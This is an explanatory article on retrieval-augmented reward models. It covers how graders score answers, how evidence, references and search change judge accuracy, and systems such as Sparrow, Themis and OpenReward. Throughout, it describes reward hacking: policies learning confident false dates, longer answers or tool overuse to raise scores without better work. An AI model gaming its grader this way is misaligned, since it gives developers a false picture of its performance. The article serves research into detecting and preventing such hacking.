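# Retrieval-augmented reward models and reward hacking

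## How reward models work and how they are gamed

A reward model is a program that reads a question and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models that have already learned to predict text. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A retrieval-augmented reward model looks up information, such as a stored answer or web search results, before it scores an answer. This is meant to keep training from rewarding false statements that sound right.

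The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and anything that scores its answers is a *grader*. Some graders are reward models in the narrow sense, which learn to score from examples of human preference. An *LLM judge* is an ordinary language model prompted to grade. A *verifier* only checks whether an answer, or one claim in it, agrees with a reference or with evidence.

### From preference pairs to a score

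Reward models usually learn from preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer a human labeler preferred. To collect these pairs for its InstructGPT models, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and one of nine yields 36. OpenAI then took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed its last layer and trained it to output a single number.

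The training target comes from an older formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives step by step. Each answer has a hidden strength, and the chance that a judge picks answer A over answer B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If one writes each strength as e raised to a score r, the chance depends only on the difference between the scores:

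P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training looks for the scores that make the labelers' recorded choices most probable. That amounts to minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the answer the labeler chose, and y⁻ is the one the labeler rejected. The loss is 0.69 when both answers have the same score, 0.13 when the chosen answer scores two points higher, and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Each training step therefore raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

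This formula uses only the labelers' choices, not whether an answer is true. The labelers who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. When the team's goals conflicted, labelers put helpfulness to the user first in the training data. The team asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluation. Adding the same constant to every score leaves the loss unchanged, as Lambert points out, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other answers.

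### From a score to a changed policy

In the next step, reinforcement learning, the policy writes its own answers to a stock of prompts and the grader scores each one as a whole. The algorithm then seeks the policy that does best on this objective:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π₀ )

The first term is the average score of the policy π's answers. The second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. Developers estimate it by averaging log π(y|x) − log π₀(y|x) over the policy's own answers, which gives zero when the two models are identical. The larger β is, the closer the policy stays to π₀ and the less it can change to increase its reward. The objective has an exact optimum, in which each answer's starting probability is raised or lowered according to its reward, but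 algorithms only approach it through small updates.

One popular algorithm is DeepSeek's Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the baseline, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains. GRPO then makes answers that score above the average more probable and answers that score below it less probable.

Two teams that train with retrieved evidence use slightly different forms of GRPO. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) omits the division. Both forms apply the resulting value equally to every word of an answer, because the grader gives the whole answer a single score.

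### Reward hacking and hallucinated reward

Suppose the prompt asks for a short biography of a minor painter born in 1871. One answer is fluent but gives the year as 1874. A second is stiffer but gives 1871, and a third states that it cannot supply the year. The reward model has no information about this painter, so it can only score the answers on their prose, apparent confidence and completeness. Suppose it gives them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, respectively. GRPO compares each score with the average of 0.6, so it makes the fluent but incorrect answer more likely, leaves the probability of the correct one roughly unchanged, and makes the third less likely.

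The reward the grader gave for "1874" is a hallucinated reward, meaning a reward for a false statement that the grader takes to be true. There is reason to expect such rewards. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human annotators often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models inherit this preference. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) builds a mathematical model of hallucination on much the same premise, which it treats as widely recognised. Neither passage measures how often graders give hallucinated rewards, and the rate surely depends on the grader and on how obscure the facts are.

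The KL penalty offers little protection here. Suppose the starting model already gave 1874 a probability of 0.3. Raising that probability to 1 adds log(1/0.3), or about 1.2, to the KL divergence. Chen, Asai and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the larger of their two models, so the penalty is about a thousandth of a point, compared with the 0.3 points that separate the fluent biography from the correct one. The penalty discourages answers to which the starting model gave very low probability, so it has little effect on a plausible wrong date.

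A hallucinated reward is an error in grading a single response. In reward hacking, also called specification gaming, a policy learns over the course of training to raise its measured reward without doing better at the intended task. This does not require an intent to deceive. For example, if a policy writes thousands of biographies during training and those with confident dates score higher than those that leave dates out, it will learn to supply a date every time. Its average score rises even though the dates are no more accurate.

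Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the true reward from the proxy, which is the reward used in training, and call the pair hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. In their example, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but the robot is rewarded only for the attic. Cleaning just the attic therefore earns a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (1 versus 0), even though its true reward is lower (1 versus 2). They also describe a pattern from earlier experiments in which both rewards rise together at first, and then the true reward collapses while the proxy keeps rising.

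They also prove that, across all policies, including those that act partly at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of the two never varies or both rank all policies identically. By that standard, a grader that can look up the painter's birth year is still hackable if it misranks anything else. They acknowledge that the standard is strict. A pair counts as hackable if a harmful change of policy exists, even if training would never find it. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much hacking a better-informed grader prevents.

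*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of reward hacking: exploiting a learned reward, gaming visible tests, tampering with the software that runs the evaluation, and neglecting qualities that nobody measures. It warns against pooling them into one rate. Graders of factual answers mostly face exploitation and neglect. A policy may produce false statements that the grader accepts, or it may write answers that are entirely true but don't address the reader's question.

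### What a grader can check against

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) attributes reward hacking to compression. A grader reduces everything that matters about an answer to one number, so answers that differ in important ways can get the same score. The grader in the example cannot distinguish the biography with 1871 from an otherwise identical one with 1874. Replacing human labelers with an LLM judge does not solve this, because the policy then learns to exploit whatever the judge overlooks. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the final answer or run the code. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues observe that no comparable test exists for long factual answers, and they consider LLM judges inadequate for the purpose because the judges themselves hallucinate. The remaining option is to give the grader outside material, and the choice of material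 matters a good deal.

A *reference answer* is an answer stored in advance that the grader treats as correct. *TruthRL* (2025) prompts its judge to assume that the stored answer is always right and to decide whether the policy's answer matches it. For the painter, the reference would be "1871" and the check would be easy. Reference answers work best for questions with short answers that somebody has already written down. Because the grader is told not to question the stored answer, any mistake in it carries over into the reward.

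Sometimes the policy writes its answer from a source in the prompt, such as an article to summarise. A grader with the same article can test whether the answer is faithful to it, which is different from whether the answer is true. If a museum leaflet in the prompt misprints a birth year as 1874, a summary that repeats 1874 is faithful but false, and one that silently corrects the date may lose points. Chen, Asai and colleagues adopt two terms from the research literature to mark this difference. Intrinsic hallucination is output that conflicts with the prompt or the supplied context. Extrinsic hallucination, which their method targets, is output that cannot be verified against the model's training data.

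*Retrieved evidence* consists of passages that a search system fetches from a document collection or the web for the grader to check the answer against. It lets the grader check answers to questions that have no stored answer, as well as long responses with dozens of checkable statements. Its weakness is that the passages may not mention a statement at all, whereas a stored answer either matches or doesn't. Someone then has to decide how to score that statement. A grader that requires support will penalize true statements about obscure people, while one that penalizes only contradictions will accept fabrications that no passage discusses.

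### Four stages of grading with evidence

Whatever material they use, retrieval-augmented reward models fetch evidence, compare it with the answer, and turn the comparison into a score, which is then used for training. Each of these four stages can fail even when the others work perfectly.

Retrieval is trivial when the reference answer is stored with the question or the source is already in the prompt. Search is harder because the system must choose a query and select a few passages from the results. It may retrieve a page about another painter with the same name who was born in 1874. The grader then has evidence for the wrong year, and every later step will treat the false biography as confirmed.

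A verifier compares the answer with the evidence. It can err by accepting a wrong answer (a false positive) or rejecting a right one (a false negative). An answer's length can contribute to false positives even when the evidence is sound. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judge models may accept very long wrong answers even when given the correct answer.

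The scoring rule then converts each verdict into a reward, and it can create bad incentives even when every verdict is correct. If a rule gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, abstention (answering "I don't know") scores the same as a wrong answer. A policy with a one-in-ten chance of guessing the painter's birth year can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so it should always guess. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* makes the same criticism of binary grading in general. Rules for long answers, which may count supported claims or look for contradictions, can be gamed in other ways.

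Training on the score can turn a rare mistake into a habit. Suppose a group of eight answers to a hard question contains no correct one, and the grader rightly gives seven of them 0 but wrongly gives the eighth a 1. In the version of GRPO that divides by the standard deviation, the eighth answer's score is about two and a half standard deviations above the group average. A correct answer in a group split evenly between right and wrong would be only about one above. The false positive is reinforced more strongly because it is the only answer scored 1, which is most likely to happen on questions the policy can't answer correctly.

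## How much evidence improves a single verdict

Training magnifies a grader's mistakes, so its initial error rate matters. Researchers can measure that rate without training anything. They take answers whose correctness they already know, have the grader judge them once with evidence and once without, and count its errors each time.

### Judges with nothing to check against

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied judges that see only a question and a proposed answer. The questions were grade-school math problems from GSM8K. The same model, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), wrote and judged the answers. It wrote four answers to each training problem and accepted or rejected each one, and Zhou then trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted, a setup called self-play. Zhou hid the correct answers from the model and used them only to count its mistakes.

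Zhou also stopped the model from reasoning at length, which held its accuracy near 20 percent and gave the judge many wrong answers to catch. The judge accepted 65 percent of these wrong answers before self-play training and 91 percent after it. Its acceptance rate for all answers rose from 72 to 94 percent. The original, untrained judge also accepted a far larger share of the new wrong answers than of the old ones, so the increase was not just due to the judge becoming more lenient. When Zhou instead rewarded exact matches with the hidden answers, the inflation in acceptance disappeared. In a repeat with a different model, Gemma-3-12B, the inflation occurred in three of five training runs.

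A short identity explains how large the gap between approval and truth can get:

share accepted − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × FPR − accuracy × FNR

The judge's false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate (FNR) is the share of right answers it rejects. Since FPR is at most 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. A bad judge can therefore do little harm when the policy is usually right. Zhou found no inflation on TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that the model already answered truthfully 89 percent of the time.

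Better judges still accepted most of the wrong answers. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted 77 percent, and a panel of three judges from different model families, which had to agree unanimously, accepted 55 percent. Zhou then told the original judge to solve each problem itself before scoring and to reject the answer if uncertain. On a sample of 128 problems, it still accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers.

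A stricter procedure lowered the false positive rate to 0.012, even though the proposed answer remained in view throughout. The judge had to write down its own answer before making any comparison, and it could accept the proposed answer only if the two matched. About 90 of the 128 answers were wrong, so this rate amounts to roughly one mistaken acceptance. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate, which was about 7 percent on these problems.

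This judge received no outside evidence. It already had the knowledge it needed, but seeing the proposed answer had misled it. Having the judge answer first requires one that can solve the problem. In a programming test, Zhou had judges pick from 16 candidate programs and compared their approval with the results of hidden unit tests. Answering first narrowed the gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but widened it from 0.588 to 0.637 for one with 1.7 billion. The method also needs an answer short enough to match exactly. A judge that has never read about the painter born in 1871 cannot work out his birth year, even if it answers first.

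### Why a judge needs the source

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) give a general version of this limit in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them, although one passage gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong with it in three separate attempts. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the error.

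The reply is right if the passages contain no price and wrong if they contain one, but a judge that reads only the reply has the same input in both cases. If it accepts the reply with probability q, it is correct with probability q in the first case and 1 − q in the second, which averages to one half for any q. A more capable judge can choose a different q, but its average accuracy on this pair will still be one half. Under the data-processing inequality, a general result in information theory, no processing of an input can add information that the input lacks. The judge can do better only if it already knows the missing fact.

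The practical importance of this depends on what judges already know, which Kumar and colleagues at the company Hosho tested on seven public datasets. They kept the model and instructions the same and changed only whether the judge saw the source. Before running the experiments, they wrote down predictions with numerical pass marks. Only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the mark, though 50 were right about the direction. The record of these predictions is in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they were written. The measurements deserve more weight than the theory that motivated them.

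The cleanest comparison uses 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. Kumar and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of unsupported claims the judge flags and the share of supported claims it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. Without the documents, the judges differed by at most 0.022, although the most expensive, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Providing the documents raised scores by about ten times that difference. Three judges are too few to show that no model could do better without the documents.

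A second dataset, RAGTruth, contains answers in which people have marked the unsupported passages. Opus without the source had an F1 score of 0.217 there, and Gemini with the source had 0.336. F1 combines the share of marked errors that a judge finds with the share of its flags that are correct. But the benefit was uneven. The source raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, perhaps because the judge could not use so much text.

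Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms, where the judge flags correct text as wrong. (Kumar and colleagues call these false positives, the reverse of the usage in which a false positive is a wrong answer that the judge accepts.) On news summaries, Gemini without the article found 93 percent of the faulty sentences but also flagged 80 percent of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 31 percent of the correct sentences and found slightly fewer of the faulty ones. A judge that flags most sentences, correct or not, is not much use as a source of reward because it penalizes true answers along with false ones.

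### How much of the source, and which source

A judge may not need the whole document. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11 percent of the source. Its recall, the share of marked errors it found, was 90.8 percent, compared with 92.7 percent when it had the full source. But false alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, so the result missed its pass mark. This is encouraging for systems that retrieve short passages, though here the sentences came from a document already known to be the right one, which a search engine would first have to find.

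The way the evidence was presented also affected the judge's accuracy. Numbering the source sentences and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88, with almost no loss of recall. Hiding the true source among ten irrelevant documents lowered recall by about five points. Asking the judge to restate the source in its own words before judging made it less accurate on summaries, even though most of the restatements were faithful.

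The judge need not be a large language model. Kumar and colleagues built a checker from a small entailment model, which tests only whether one statement follows from another, and linked its results into a graph of claims and evidence. Given the source, the checker found 92.7 percent of the marked errors in 390 RAGTruth answers, compared with 91.5 percent for Gemini, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. It failed on summaries, flagging 92 percent of the correct ones because it treated paraphrases as unsupported.

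Giving the judge the wrong document can be worse than giving it none. False alarms per error-free answer rose from 12.4 with no source to 20.9 with the source for a different question, compared with 7.5 with the true source. The comparison is a little rough because the 12.4 comes from 100 error-free answers and the 20.9 from 50. Recall also rose, from 0.607 to 0.761, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to the judge flagging more text and sometimes hitting a real error. The swapped sources were mostly unrelated to the answers, so the experiment did not test the effect of a page about the painter's namesake.

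All these RAGTruth recall figures depend on deciding whether a judge's complaint refers to the error that a person marked. A small language model made that decision, and by its count the source raised the share of errors found from 65 to 91 percent in the main run. Under a stricter rule, which counted any overlap with the quoted text, the share was 95 percent without the source and 92 percent with it. The stricter rule overstates recall for a judge that quotes nearly everything, but no person checked the decisions made by either method. The results for the 1,100 labeled claims are safer to rely on because they need no such matching.

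### When a reference answer helps

Many training sets already include a good answer to each question, but giving the judge that answer instead of the source did not improve its verdicts on news summaries. Kumar and colleagues had a correct, human-written reference summary for every article. A judge given only this reference scored 0.552 in balanced accuracy, compared with 0.565 with no evidence.

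Giving the judge the reference as well as the article did more damage. Precision, the share of complaints that are justified, was 0.544 without evidence and 0.739 with the article, but fell to 0.579 with both, losing 82 percent of the gain. The share of correct sentences that the judge wrongly flagged rose from 31 to 70 percent. The likely reason is that two good summaries of one article select different facts. If the reference leaves out a detail that the policy's summary includes, the judge may call the detail unsupported even though it is in the article. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge relies on the reference because comparing two short texts is easier than searching a long one, but they did not test this.

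Questions with a single correct answer gave the opposite result. On 500 pairs of right and wrong answers from HaluEval, a dataset of deliberately hallucinated text, balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither source nor reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because the correct answers in this test repeat it. But the judge also caught somewhat more of the wrong answers with the reference (88 percent) than with the source (85 percent). A stored "1871" is enough to check an answer about the painter's birth year, whereas a stored biography of him does not contain every true sentence someone could write about his life.

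Each result comes from one judge and one dataset, and the second was an exploratory run. There is also contrary evidence on open-ended tasks. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that earlier prompts, which included a reference but gave little guidance on using it, were only modestly better than prompts without one. Telling the judge to choose whichever of two answers was closer to the reference produced clear improvements. The two findings are compatible because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from finding unsupported sentences in one, and a detail missing from the reference does less harm when the judge only compares overall closeness. Still, a judge with this instruction will tend to mark down a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference.

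A reference also helps only if the judge follows it rather than its own beliefs. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) examines this problem. Those beliefs can also cause errors when there is no reference. On the HaluEval questions, a judge without the source wrongly flagged 54 percent of correct answers when it was given the question and the answer, but only 20 percent when it was given the answer alone. The question may have led the judge to generate its own answer and reject any that differed, but the two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause is uncertain.

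### Revising on a judge's feedback

Wrong verdicts do more damage once a system acts on them. Kumar and colleagues sent complaints from the judge, Gemini, back to the model that had written the answer, asked it to revise, and scored the revision with a program. They used the HaluEval questions, GSM8K, and IFEval, whose instructions set checkable requirements such as length or format. For comparison, some models received only an instruction to revise, and others received a perfectly accurate report of what had failed.

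| Passing after one revision | IFEval | HaluEval questions | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge without the source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from a judge with the source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told only to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfectly accurate report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Feedback from the uninformed judge lowered the system's scores on IFEval and HaluEval. On GSM8K, the loss was within the margin of error. On IFEval, the feedback led the model to fix 90 requirements but break 331 that it had already met. When told only to revise, the model fixed 98 and broke 56. In a smaller run of three rounds, the pass rate fell from 85 percent to 73, then 71, then 68.

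The IFEval judge had unusually little information, since it saw the response but not the instruction. In a follow-up, it saw the user's request without the specific requirements, and the pass rate still fell by eight points. The HaluEval setup is closer to ordinary use because the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. The loss there was hardly different from the loss after an instruction to revise without feedback, so one cannot confidently attribute it to the feedback.

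A judge needs the evidence to give reliable feedback, but it must also read that evidence correctly. Gemini's feedback made no clear difference on HaluEval or GSM8K even when it had the source. Kumar and colleagues also tested Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Its feedback improved results on all three datasets when it had the source and worsened them when it did not, although the GSM8K loss was again within the margin of error.

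### Searching only when the judge is unsure

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the source. In ordinary use, a judge may have to search for it, which takes time. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) designed a judge that searches only when necessary.

The judge first decides from memory whether an answer is true or false. The system reads off the probability p that the judge assigned to "true" and computes its uncertainty:

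U = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

U is zero when the judge is certain and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when p is one half. If U is below a first threshold, the verdict stands. Otherwise the system enters the original question into a web search engine, adds the top three results to the prompt and runs the judge again. If the new uncertainty is below a second threshold, the second verdict stands. If not, the system withholds a verdict and leaves the case for a person.

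In one case, the judge checked the claim that Steve Carell voices Jack Kahuna Laguna in the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. It first confirmed the claim from memory as well documented, then changed its verdict when the search results named Johnny Depp.

Badshah and colleagues measured the accuracy of verdicts on two models' answers to 2,000 questions from each of four public datasets. Each cell gives the percentage of correct verdicts, first from memory and then with search results, before the system withholds any verdicts.

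| Answers from | Judge | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | 68 → 79 | 52 → 71 | 47 → 84 | 54 → 69 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 71 → 84 | 54 → 79 | 44 → 88 | 58 → 76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | 78 → 86 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 88 | 67 → 78 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 77 → 82 | 63 → 78 | 68 → 88 | 68 → 78 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-4B | 75 → 81 | 62 → 69 | 60 → 75 | 63 → 68 |
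| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-8B | 78 → 81 | 63 → 71 | 61 → 77 | 65 → 69 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-14B | 78 → 82 | 64 → 72 | 66 → 77 | 67 → 72 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 72 → 78 | 63 → 70 | 64 → 77 | 64 → 68 |

Search results helped in every case. The largest gain was on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and works. Qwen3-8B's score for judging its own answers there rose from 44 percent from memory, which is worse than chance, to 88 percent with search. Evidence also narrowed the differences between judges. On the same PopQA answers, their scores ranged from 44 to 68 percent from memory and from 84 to 88 percent with search, which fits what Kumar and colleagues found with a different set of judges. The gains were much smaller, 3 to 16 points, for answers from the larger Llama model. The labels are imperfect because another language model decided whether each answer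 matched the stored one.

The two thresholds determine how often the system issues a wrong verdict. To set them, Badshah and colleagues run the judge on a calibration set of answers with known labels. For each pair of thresholds, they count how many verdicts the system would issue and how many would be wrong. The observed error rate could be low by luck, so they compute a Clopper-Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate still reasonably consistent with the count. At 95 percent confidence, a pair that produces 10 errors in 100 verdicts has a bound of about 16 percent, while a pair that produces 1 error in 10 has a bound of about 39 percent. If the user tolerates an error rate of up to 20 percent, only the first pair qualifies. Among the qualifying pairs, the system uses the one that issues the most verdicts.

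In the tests, the average error rate stayed at or below the target for every combination of judge, answering model and dataset. With a 20 percent target, adding search raised the share of Natural Questions cases in which Qwen3-8B could issue a verdict on its own answers from 7 to 82 percent. On HotpotQA, the same judge issued verdicts in 5 percent of cases from memory, 57 percent with the search prompt but no search results, and 74 percent with both. Most of that increase seems to come from the wording of the prompt, which casts doubt on Badshah and colleagues' claim that such gains come from the retrieved evidence.

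The guarantee also has a statistical gap, because the Clopper-Pearson bound holds for a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system tries many pairs and keeps the best. Badshah and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a corrected version, which lowers the 82 percent on Natural Questions to 5 percent and the 74 percent on HotpotQA to 30 percent. They consider the correction far too cautious, and the error rates in their tests suggest they are right, but the guarantee is proven only for the corrected version.

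Using the judge's verdicts as rewards creates a more basic problem. The proof assumes that new answers come from the same source as the calibration answers, and Badshah and colleagues state that any change to the answering model requires a new calibration. Reinforcement learning changes the answering model at every step, pushing it toward answers the judge accepts. Suppose the judge is confidently wrong about one kind of answer, such as a birth year that belongs to a namesake, and right about everything else. If such answers make up 5 percent of the calibration set, the judge's error rate is 5 percent, well below a target of 20 percent. If the policy then learns that these answers earn full reward and produces them 40 percent of the time, the error rate rises to 40 percent, even though the judge and thresholds haven't changed. Recalibrating during training would reveal the change, but it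 requires fresh answers with known labels each time, and a shortage of those is usually the reason for using such a judge.

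## Reward models trained to read references or search for them

When a judge finds evidence in its prompt, it weighs that evidence however its general training taught it to. Developers can instead train a reward model with the evidence in view, so that it learns from examples how far a passage should change a score. The formula hardly changes. The score r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, e), where e is a caption, a web excerpt or some other text, and the Bradley-Terry loss for a pair of answers becomes

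loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺, e⁺) − r(x, y⁻, e⁻) )

The two answers may share one piece of evidence, or each may have its own. The reward model then needs the same kind of evidence when it scores the policy's answers. But the model can ignore the evidence e and still reach a low loss if length or tone is enough to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one.

### History: three early systems (2022–2023)

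*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a research chatbot that could search Google before replying. Raters saw a conversation and four possible replies. Two of the replies had no source. For each of the other two, Sparrow had written a search query, retrieved a web excerpt of up to 500 characters and based its reply on the excerpt, which raters saw beside the reply. Raters chose the best of the four replies and recorded whether each was plausible and, if it came with an excerpt, whether the excerpt supported it.

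The preference model was a copy of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, of which only the last 16 layers were open to retraining. It read the conversation together with any search result and gave each reply a score. Its main loss extends Bradley-Terry to more than two answers:

P(raters choose reply i) = e^r(i) / (sum of e^r(j) over all replies j)

Each comparison also included a random reply from the rest of the data, which taught the model to give off-topic text a low score. An additional loss trained it to predict whether raters had found a sourced reply plausible and supported. Glaese and colleagues then trained the policy by reinforcement learning. The reward combined the preference score with a score for following rules of conduct, such as not offering financial advice.

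Raters judged 78 percent of the final system's sourced replies to be both plausible and supported, compared with 61 percent for a baseline that always searched and had no further training. Much of the gain came from using the reward models to pick the best of eight candidate replies. With that selection, the model without further training reached 71 percent. The policy trained by reinforcement learning reached only 68 percent with two candidates.

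Raters checked each reply only against its excerpt, and Glaese and colleagues did not investigate whether the sources were trustworthy. They suspect that convincing web pages are one reason people could still get Sparrow to give medical advice or repeat stereotypes.

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to questions about images in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). In early runs, their reward model often missed details the policy had invented. They had built it from the same model as the policy, so it had the same trouble matching words to images. To address this, they added text about the image to the reward model's input, either five captions or three written explanations of the correct answer.

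For each training pair, one model wrote two answers to the same question, and paid workers chose the answer with less invented content or, if neither had any, the more helpful one. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 of these preferences for about $3,000 and used them to train the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss, with the added text present. They then trained the policy against the reward model using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

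To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues wrote 96 questions designed to provoke invented details and had GPT-4 score the answers. The policy scored 1.8 before reinforcement learning, 1.8 after training with an ordinary reward model, and 2.1 after training with the augmented one. Training with the ordinary reward model did raise the policy's score on a general helpfulness test, from 86.3 to 93.4. They attribute this pattern to reward hacking, in which the policy earned reward by writing longer answers rather than more accurate ones.

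The added text may not explain all of the improvement. The augmented version also penalized length and rewarded correct answers to closed questions, and the comparison did not separate the effects of these changes from that of the captions. The share of answers containing invented content did not fall: it was 67 percent before reinforcement learning and 68 percent after. GPT-4's score also depended on how informative an answer was, so the policy may have become more informative without inventing less.

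In these two systems, something other than the reward model supplied the evidence. Themis, which Li, Chai and colleagues (2023) describe in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, fetches its own. It is a model with 7 billion parameters that can call seven tools, including a calculator, a translator, Wikipedia and Google search. Before scoring an answer, it writes down whether it needs a tool, calls one, reads the result and writes a short rationale. Its loss adds ordinary next-word prediction to the pairwise term:

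total loss = pairwise loss + loss on tool calls + loss on tool results + loss on rationale

Li and colleagues drew the 13,604 training pairs from several sources. For Wikipedia search, they took questions and correct answers from an existing dataset and asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that looked just as good. For weather questions, they got the correct answer from a weather service and altered it to make the wrong one. They took the Google pairs from an earlier collection of human preferences. GPT-4 also wrote the example tool calls and rationales.

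Themis ranked 93.3 percent of test pairs correctly, compared with 75.6 percent for the same base model trained without tools. The reported improvement of 17.7 percent is therefore a difference in percentage points. About 12 of those points come from the test set's 300 translation pairs. The reward model without tools ranked only 34 percent of these correctly, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing.

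Search contributed very little to this average. On the Wikipedia pairs, accuracy rose from 92.6 to 93.3 percent, and on the Google pairs it fell from 72.4 to 64.9 percent. The Google figure is rough because it is based on 134 pairs. When Li and colleagues trained a separate version for each tool, Themis did better on these pairs than the reward model without tools (76.1 against 65.1 percent). They also trained policies with PPO against both kinds of reward model. In a test of 200 prompts, which they call preliminary, human raters favored the Themis-trained policy on all four types of task, by an average of 32 percent.

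### OpenReward: a judge that decides when to search

*OpenReward* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to answers several hundred words long. The model reads a question and two answers together and picks the better answer instead of giving a score. While reasoning, it can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of scientific papers, or PubMed, a medical database, and read the results before continuing. Its prompt encourages searching whenever the model needs evidence for its judgment and includes an instruction to stop after two failed attempts.

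Example tool calls are unnecessary here, because OpenReward learns to search by reinforcement learning, using GRPO on groups of five attempts at each training pair. The reward for an attempt is

R = R_verdict + λ · R_tool if the verdict is right, and R = 0 if it is wrong

R_verdict is 1 for a correct verdict, R_tool is 1 for choosing the correct tool, and λ is 0.5. A correct verdict therefore earns 1.5 after a search with the correct tool and 1 without a search.

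Hu and colleagues tested removing each part of this rule. When they rewarded only right verdicts, the model avoided searching and its accuracy dropped noticeably. When they rewarded tool use even after wrong verdicts, it searched far too often. They call this reward hacking, and the model in training here was the grader itself. Doubling λ made no significant difference. The full rule gives no bonus for pointless searches that end in a wrong verdict, but it rewards choosing the right tool whether or not the search results influence the verdict.

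### Training pairs made by withholding a document

Hu and colleagues built 27,000 training pairs without human labels. For each pair, they picked a document, had a language model write a question about it, and had a model answer the question twice, once with the document and once without. They labeled the answer written with the document as the better one. This method is cheap and works in any field with documents. However, the label only records which answer was written with the document, and that answer is not necessarily the better one.

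Hu and colleagues tested OpenReward on 2,000 further pairs made the same way. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge picked the answer written with the document. Guessing would score 50. An arrow marks the change in a general-purpose model's score when they gave it search tools and told it to use them.

| Judge | Wikipedia | Science | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
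| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 75.0 → 77.0 | 46.0 → 48.0 | 33.0 → 34.0 | 51.3 → 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 70.0 → 76.4 | 48.2 → 58.6 | 44.0 → 53.4 | 54.1 → 62.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.2 → 72.5 | 46.6 → 54.6 | 36.0 → 42.4 | 51.6 → 56.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.6 → 75.6 | 49.2 → 56.1 | 51.1 → 58.0 | 58.3 → 63.2 |
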